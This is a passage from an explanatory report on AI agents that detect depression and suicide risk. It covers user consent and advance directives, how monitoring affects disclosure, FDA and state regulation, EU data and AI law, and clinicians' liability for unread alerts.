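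A service that reserves the right to override a patient's refusal when their life is in danger can't honestly present this as a choice. It should give plain notice, such as "if we believe your life is in immediate danger, we may call the emergency services even if you ask us not to". Anyone who finds this unacceptable can then decide not to use the agent. Danger to other people is a separate matter, because the person who needs protection is not the one who refused. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found that writers on the subject had not settled whether chatbots should follow the rules that can require therapists to warn potential victims.

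### Deciding while well

Consent given in advance could avoid some of these conflicts. Psychiatry already uses advance directives, documents in which patients set out, while well, how they want to be treated if they become too ill to decide. In a stronger version, often called a Ulysses contract, the patient asks others to ignore a later refusal. The name comes from the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

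Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that, in focus groups, members of peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden. Someone in that state is unlikely to nominate a friend when a chatbot suggests it. The participants in Belgium also said that people rely less on their own judgement in difficult times.

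But a well person may misjudge what they will want when ill. They may never have had a visit from the police, or the person they named as a contact may since have become an ex-partner they fear. A binding instruction also needs someone to decide that the illness has begun, and that decision would partly depend on a detector. If the detector wrongly signals illness, the service will override a clear-headed person by following a choice they have since changed.

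Trusted Contact lets users remove the contact at any time, so their earlier choice never binds them. Delaying removal by a day would protect someone who deletes their contact in a crisis, but it would also leave someone exposed to a contact who had become abusive, and a company can't tell these cases apart. Immediate removal therefore seems right for a general chatbot. A clinic that knows the patient could offer a firmer agreement, limited at first to phone calls, and review it with them every few months.

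### Whether monitoring stops people confiding

People may tell an agent things because nobody else is listening. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues mention a small study in which people opened up more when they thought they were talking to a computer. If users know a clinician may call, some will say less. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that their notice may have led some participants to underreport suicidal thoughts.

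The strongest argument for screening users without telling them is that a detector can find only what people disclose, and a warning could stop those who most need help from disclosing it. On this view, software that acts only on strong evidence does no harm to the many users it never flags, and the benefit to the few it does flag outweighs the secrecy.

The secrecy can't last, however, because the first call reveals the screening. After that, every user has reason to wonder what else the service does without telling them, and they may lose more trust in it than if it had been open from the start. Users who don't know they are being screened also can't choose to go elsewhere. Sehgal and colleagues opposed silent screening of ChatGPT histories because their detector was too weak, but users would lose this choice even if the detector were perfect.

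A 1997 trial by Ford and colleagues in *JAMA* provides some evidence on how much people hold back. American teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 47 per cent were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39 per cent when the doctor did not mention it. The appointment was imaginary and the setting very different, but the result suggests a real, moderate effect.

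The Sona figures partly fit this. Despite the notice, 133 of the 650 people in July answered item 9 positively on the first form. In April, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached talked to the chatbot again after their alert. Neither figure measures what people withheld. The participants were also paid, which may have kept some of them talking.

A rough calculation shows how many people a notice about monitoring could silence before it did more harm than good. Suppose 100 people would tell an unmonitored agent about suicidal thoughts, and the notice stops some of them from doing so. Suppose also that a detector catches 95 per cent of the rest, and that clinicians reach 42 per cent of those it catches, the same share they reached among people who triggered alerts in July.

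| People silenced by the notice | People who still confide | People whom clinicians reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 36 |
| 16 | 84 | 34 |
| 29 | 71 | 28 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 |

The second row assumes the same proportional drop as in the teenagers' trial. At about 29, the service deters as many people from speaking openly as it reaches. These outcomes are not equally important, since a person who stays silent loses only the agent's reply and perhaps a crisis line number, while someone who gets a call may gain a safety plan. But the table shows that a better rate of contact can make up for some loss of candour, and that a service with nobody to make the calls would reduce candour with no benefit in return.

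Developers could measure the effect by giving new users differently worded but truthful notices and comparing how many later disclose suicidal thoughts. An anonymous questionnaire at the end could show how many had held back. Reserving calls for the most serious cases, as Glasner and colleagues propose, might also reassure people who want to mention a passing thought without setting off a response.

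### Keeping the agent without the monitoring

Some people will want to use an agent but refuse the monitoring. The argument for allowing this is that they would probably go unmonitored anyway, perhaps by using a general chatbot with weaker safeguards or by telling nobody. Consent also means little if people who refuse lose the only support they can afford.

A provider can reply that some patients who refuse monitoring will be in danger, and that accepting their refusal means switching off the only part of the system that could detect it. Hospitals, similarly, do not let patients decline to have a nurse on the ward. Staff may also reasonably expect to be blamed for a death that the software would have predicted.

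Separating the permissions resolves much of this disagreement. An agent has to process what the user writes to hold a conversation, so it should always respond to a statement about suicide by asking whether the person is safe and offering a crisis line. Nobody needs to be able to turn that off. Patients should be able to refuse weekly severity scores, analysis of night-time use and estimates from the voice, and still keep the agent. These measures reveal things that people have not said, their errors are large, and a missed estimate is seldom urgent.

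It is difficult to decide whether patients should be able to refuse crisis alerts to clinicians. A clinic that provides an agent as part of treatment can defensibly require these alerts, because patients can still see their therapist without using the agent. A stand-alone app has less justification for requiring them, particularly if its users have no other care. It could let people decline calls, explain what they are giving up, and have the agent ask again after a serious disclosure, when they may feel differently.

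A clinic that lets patients refuse analysis has to account for those refusals in its figures. If 30 of 100 patients decline and the software flags 10 of the others, the clinic has 10 flags among 70 patients and no information from the software about the other 30. Those patients may have refused because they are private or because they are hiding something from their clinician. Someone should ask them how they are at their next appointment, as a clinician would have done before the software existed.

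## What regulators and the law require

A company that sells a depression detector may need a regulator's authorisation, a legal basis for analysing conversations and a plan for users who mention suicide. In the United States, federal law covers medical devices, while several states have their own rules for chatbots. The European Union has separate laws on personal data, medical devices and AI.

### When a detector is a medical device

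Under US federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, judges this intention from the product's design and distribution as well as the maker's claims. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), written for a panel of outside experts, defines mental health diagnostics to include any device intended to contribute to a patient's assessment, evaluation, monitoring or diagnosis. Software that alerts a clinician that a patient seems to be getting worse would therefore fit this definition, even if it does not identify a disorder.

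The law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and the software does not analyse a medical signal. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, the FDA has removed a passage from its guidance that denied this exemption to software that produces a risk score. The change could help a simple tool that shows which answers produced the score, but probably not a neural network that turns a week of conversation into one number, because a clinician can't check how it did so.

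### What the De Novo route asks for

Most makers of moderate-risk devices show the FDA that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of depression detector may have no equivalent, in which case its maker can use the De Novo route for novel devices of low to moderate risk. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category of device, and makers of later products can try to show equivalence to the first.

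According to Gupta (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, the FDA may require makers of new mental health diagnostics to validate the software, test it clinically, manage its risks and monitor its performance after launch. They may also have to explain the device's benefits, risks and proper use.

The evidence a device needs depends on what its maker claims it does. A device that measures severity needs accurate scores that stay stable when the measurement is repeated. For one that monitors symptoms, the FDA may want data over time showing that it reliably detects clinically meaningful changes. A study with one estimate per person, like the test of Ash's model, could therefore support a claim about severity but not one about deterioration. Gupta, an assistant director at the FDA, treats predicting self-harm as a further function.

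According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee wanted trials of AI therapy to report how often a device misses safety events. It was much more worried about devices that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. Members thought current AI could not reliably assess severity, detect suicidality or rule out other illnesses in that setting. Their advice does not bind the FDA, and the meeting did not cover general chatbots. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition.

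### How a wellness label avoids review

Software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* guidance (January 2026) also covers some low-risk products that mention a disease, such as an app that tracks sleep and exercise to help people live well with anxiety. The FDA does not intend to examine these products, and it notes that their wellness status does not show that they are safe or effective.

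A product loses this status if its maker intends it for screening or monitoring a disease, if its alerts recommend specific clinical action, or if it refers to diagnostic thresholds. The guidance allows a notice that an evaluation by a health professional may be helpful, if the notice names no condition and is not part of ongoing monitoring. An app could therefore suggest that a user talk to a professional. It would probably need authorisation if it told the user that their conversations indicated moderately severe depression, or sent that estimate to a clinician.

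At the public hearing during the FDA meeting, Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI presented Ash as an app for everyday struggles such as stress and relationship problems. According to the meeting transcript, he argued that such products should be handled through labelling, education and transparency rather than heavier regulation. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, objected that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

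The company's own data support her concern, since most Ash users who filled in the PHQ-9 for Tieleman and colleagues scored 10 or more. A wellness label describes the company's intended use for the product but doesn't limit who signs up.

The rules may also lead some companies to leave out depression detection. An app that never estimates depression can remain a wellness product, while a company whose app estimates it and alerts a clinician takes on the cost of clinical trials and FDA review. The review is justified, because a wrong estimate can mislead a clinician.

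### Kintsugi's years with the FDA

Kintsugi, which tried to detect depression from short voice recordings, chose the medical route. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, its founder, Grace Chang, showed the advisory committee a timeline of four one-hour preliminary meetings with the FDA.

| Year | Subjects of the meeting |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The De Novo route, and what to count as the correct diagnosis |
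| 2023 | The tool's intended use, pilot results and the design of the main trial |
| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, the statistical plan and how to settle disputed diagnoses |
| 2025 | Clinical usefulness, and the design of studies on precision and on how people use the tool |

The main trial compared the tool with the SCID-5, a structured diagnostic interview conducted by a clinician. This was a more demanding standard than the PHQ-9 used in Kintsugi's published study. Chang's slides do not include the trial's sensitivity or specificity. She argued that even if the tool gave no result for 35 per cent of patients, it would still screen about 15 times as many people as American primary care does now. Her argument assumes that clinics would use the tool at every visit, and it counts every definite result as a benefit, whether or not the result is correct.

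Kintsugi closed in February 2026, and accounts of its dealings with the FDA differ. Chang's closing statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, mentions having "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which could suggest success. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026), an article for The Verge, reports that the company failed to secure clearance in time, which a reader could take for a refusal.

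Kintsugi almost certainly ran out of money before the FDA could decide on its De Novo submission. The FDA's minutes from November 2025 describe the submission as "upcoming", so the agency had not yet received a complete request to rule on. In her closing statement three months later, Chang mentioned no refusal and blamed timing, luck and a distressed market. Hart, who interviewed her, reports that the money ran out while the company was waiting for its final submission, and that federal government shutdowns had slowed the process. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) states that Kintsugi never filed. Innolitics sells regulatory advice and has an interest in such stories, but its account fits the minutes.

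According to Innolitics, Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work, more than half of the $30 million that Chang gives as its total investment. Innolitics argues that the company might have survived if it had called its product a wellness tool. That may be true, but the tool would then have gone into use without an FDA review of the trial. Four hours of formal meetings in four years seems very little, and granting Chang's request for more FDA staff and quicker feedback would not have required a lower standard of evidence.

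Kintsugi released most of its technology for anyone to use. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the records of training and testing that regulators expect. A company that builds on the models would therefore probably have to repeat much of the validation. Employers or insurers could also use the models without clinical safeguards. Chang replied that the organisations with the strongest motives for misuse face the highest barriers to it, and that she worried more about the models going unused.

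### Use before authorisation

The FDA has since created a way for some companies to gather evidence while treating patients. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA can agree not to enforce its requirement for prior authorisation when clinicians use a device in a particular Medicare payment programme. Eligible conditions include depression and anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and expects them to use the data they collect to apply for authorisation later.

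In August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that Limbic and SonderMind had become the first two behavioural health companies in the FDA pilot. Limbic's service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient.

Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) adds that these clinicians receive safety alerts in real time and the service excludes people with suicidal thoughts. This lowers the risk at enrolment, but the service depends on its detector if a patient becomes suicidal later. Limbic's model for recognising suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others had an F1 of 0.69 on 2,626 messages. If its sensitivity and positive predictive value were equal, it would miss 31 per cent of such messages, and 31 per cent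 of its alerts would be false. Clinicians also review the sessions, which may catch some of the misses.

The FDA is still working out its general approach. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative AI devices (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to Innolitics, one idea is to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it gives developers no new rules to rely on.

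### What states demand of chatbots

State laws cover many products that the FDA does not review. California's SB 243 and New York's companion law apply to chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, while Illinois's law concerns therapy.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 | August 2025 |
| Must the operator detect suicidal thoughts? | In effect, because it must respond when a user expresses them | Yes, with reasonable efforts | No |
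| Must it refer the user to a crisis service? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must it report to the state? | Yearly, from July 2027 | No | No |
| Must a human clinician take part? | No | No | Yes, in therapy |
| Does it require detection of worsening depression? | No | No | No |

In California, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis line or similar service. The operator must also file a yearly report that includes the number of referrals and its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, but no personal information about users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to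 its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

Neither state sets a minimum sensitivity. California requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but a yearly count of referrals can't show how many people the chatbot missed. An operator can satisfy both laws by displaying a crisis line number, without alerting a clinician or checking whether the user called. The Ash audit applied much the same standard.

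Illinois law bars licensed therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or "detect emotions or mental states". A therapist who used an agent to estimate a client's depression would probably break the last rule, even if the therapist reviewed every estimate. The law lets AI analyse anonymised data to track clients' progress, but an alert has to identify the client. The law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so a family doctor might be allowed to use a detector that a psychologist could not.

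The ban seems a poor way to protect patients. Therapists often fail to notice that a client is getting worse, and a warning that a therapist checks carries much less risk than a chatbot acting as a therapist. It would make more sense to ban unvalidated detectors or software that acts on its own estimates.

Nevada passed a law in 2025 limiting AI in mental health care. Utah's law on mental health chatbots mainly covers disclosure, advertising and the sale of users' data. Neither law requires an operator to look for depression that is worsening but has not reached a crisis.

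### Health data and automated decisions in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about physical or mental health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection can cover information that reveals a protected fact only indirectly. An estimate of depression is therefore very likely to be health data, even if the messages it is based on never mention health.

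A company may process health data only on a ground listed in the regulation. An app will usually need the user's explicit consent, which must be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. A clinic may instead be able to rely on the ground for medical diagnosis and care, if the people responsible for the data have a duty of professional secrecy. Another ground allows processing to protect someone's life, but only when that person is physically or legally unable to consent, so a company can't use it to monitor all its users in case one becomes suicidal.

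Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automatically sending the police would probably have such an effect, but a message suggesting a crisis line probably would not. If such a decision uses health data, the company needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must also have safeguards for the person.

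A system with a human reviewer can still fall under the rule on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. If staff requested a welfare check whenever a risk score passed a threshold, a court might treat the score as the decision. Avoiding this requires reviewers who have the time, evidence and authority to disagree with the software.

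### Device law and the AI Act

Under EU law, as under American law, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. The EU definition includes monitoring and predicting disease, so it covers software that detects worsening depression, but it excludes lifestyle and well-being software. A detector that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, rising to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A manufacturer could argue for class IIa for a tool that prompts a conversation about low mood, but would find this harder for one that decides which suicidal patients get an urgent call. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must check devices in all three classes.

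A detector that needs independent assessment as a medical device is also high-risk under the EU AI Act. Its manufacturer must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The act separately lists software for triaging patients in emergency care as high-risk, a category that could include some crisis detectors.

The EU AI Act originally applied its high-risk rules to listed uses, such as emergency triage, from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most of the high-risk rules would not apply to them directly. Before relying on the original dates, developers need to check whether, and in what form, these proposals have become law.

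Since February 2025 the act has also banned software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as voice, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that used a well-being agent to analyse staff voices for low mood could break this rule. A detector that used only text would not, because the act does not treat written words as biometric data. It is unclear whether depression counts as an emotion under this rule. A company that claims the medical exception will also find it hard to argue that its product is only for wellness.

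### Duties to protect and to keep confidence

Therapists must keep what patients tell them confidential, with some exceptions. In the best-known American case, a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who recognises a serious danger of violence to another person, or should have recognised it, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many states adopted some version of this duty, with some requiring a warning and others only permitting one.

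A clinician's duty is different when patients are a danger to themselves. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to require a psychiatrist to warn a suicidal patient's parents, but accepted that psychiatrists must take reasonable steps to prevent a suicide. Depending on the danger, these might include asking about a suicide plan, seeing the patient sooner or arranging hospital care. US health privacy rules let clinicians disclose information when they believe in good faith that it is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. An estimate that someone's depression has worsened by five points would rarely meet that test, but it can go to the patient's own therapist as part of treatment.

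These duties apply to professionals and the organisations that employ them. A chatbot isn't licensed, and a company that offers only a wellness app may have no clinician and no patients in the legal sense. American health privacy rules often don't apply to such a company, although consumer protection law may.

### When nobody reads the alert

Suppose an agent sends an alert on Friday night, nobody opens it, and the patient attempts suicide on Sunday. To win a negligence claim in the United States, the patient or family would generally have to show that the clinic or company had a duty of care, failed to act reasonably, and caused the harm through that failure. Courts have not settled how these requirements apply to software alerts.

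The case against a clinic would be fairly strong if the clinic had given the patient the agent and promised that staff would monitor it. Courts already hear claims that doctors failed to act on abnormal test results. An alert in a patient's record is similar, and the software's log would show when it arrived. Under American law, people can also be liable if they undertake to protect someone and do it carelessly, particularly if that person relied on them. A patient who believed that a clinician was reading the alerts might not have called anyone else.

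The clinic could reply that most alerts were false and that no reasonable clinician would treat each one as an emergency. It could also argue that a call would not have prevented the attempt, since many people never answer such calls. Both arguments could succeed, but they would be weaker if the clinic had chosen a low threshold and then employed too few people to read the alerts.

Clinics may therefore avoid detectors, because an unread warning looks worse in court than no warning. This concern is reasonable, but it does not justify excusing clinics that ignore alerts. A clinic can reduce its legal risk and protect patients by telling them when staff read alerts and offering another source of help outside those hours. This notice makes it harder for a patient to claim that they relied on constant monitoring, though it may not excuse a clinician who sees an alert and does nothing.

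It is also unclear how the clinic and the developer would share liability. At the FDA meeting, Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, argued that developers should be primarily accountable when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily pointed out that the organisations using the software are usually liable, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen feared that companies would use FDA authorisation as a shield against people they had harmed.

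A lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar issue for general chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The claim depends partly on whether a company that detects danger for one purpose, such as moderating content, must also act on it to protect the user. If courts decide it must, companies will need people to read the alerts their systems already produce.
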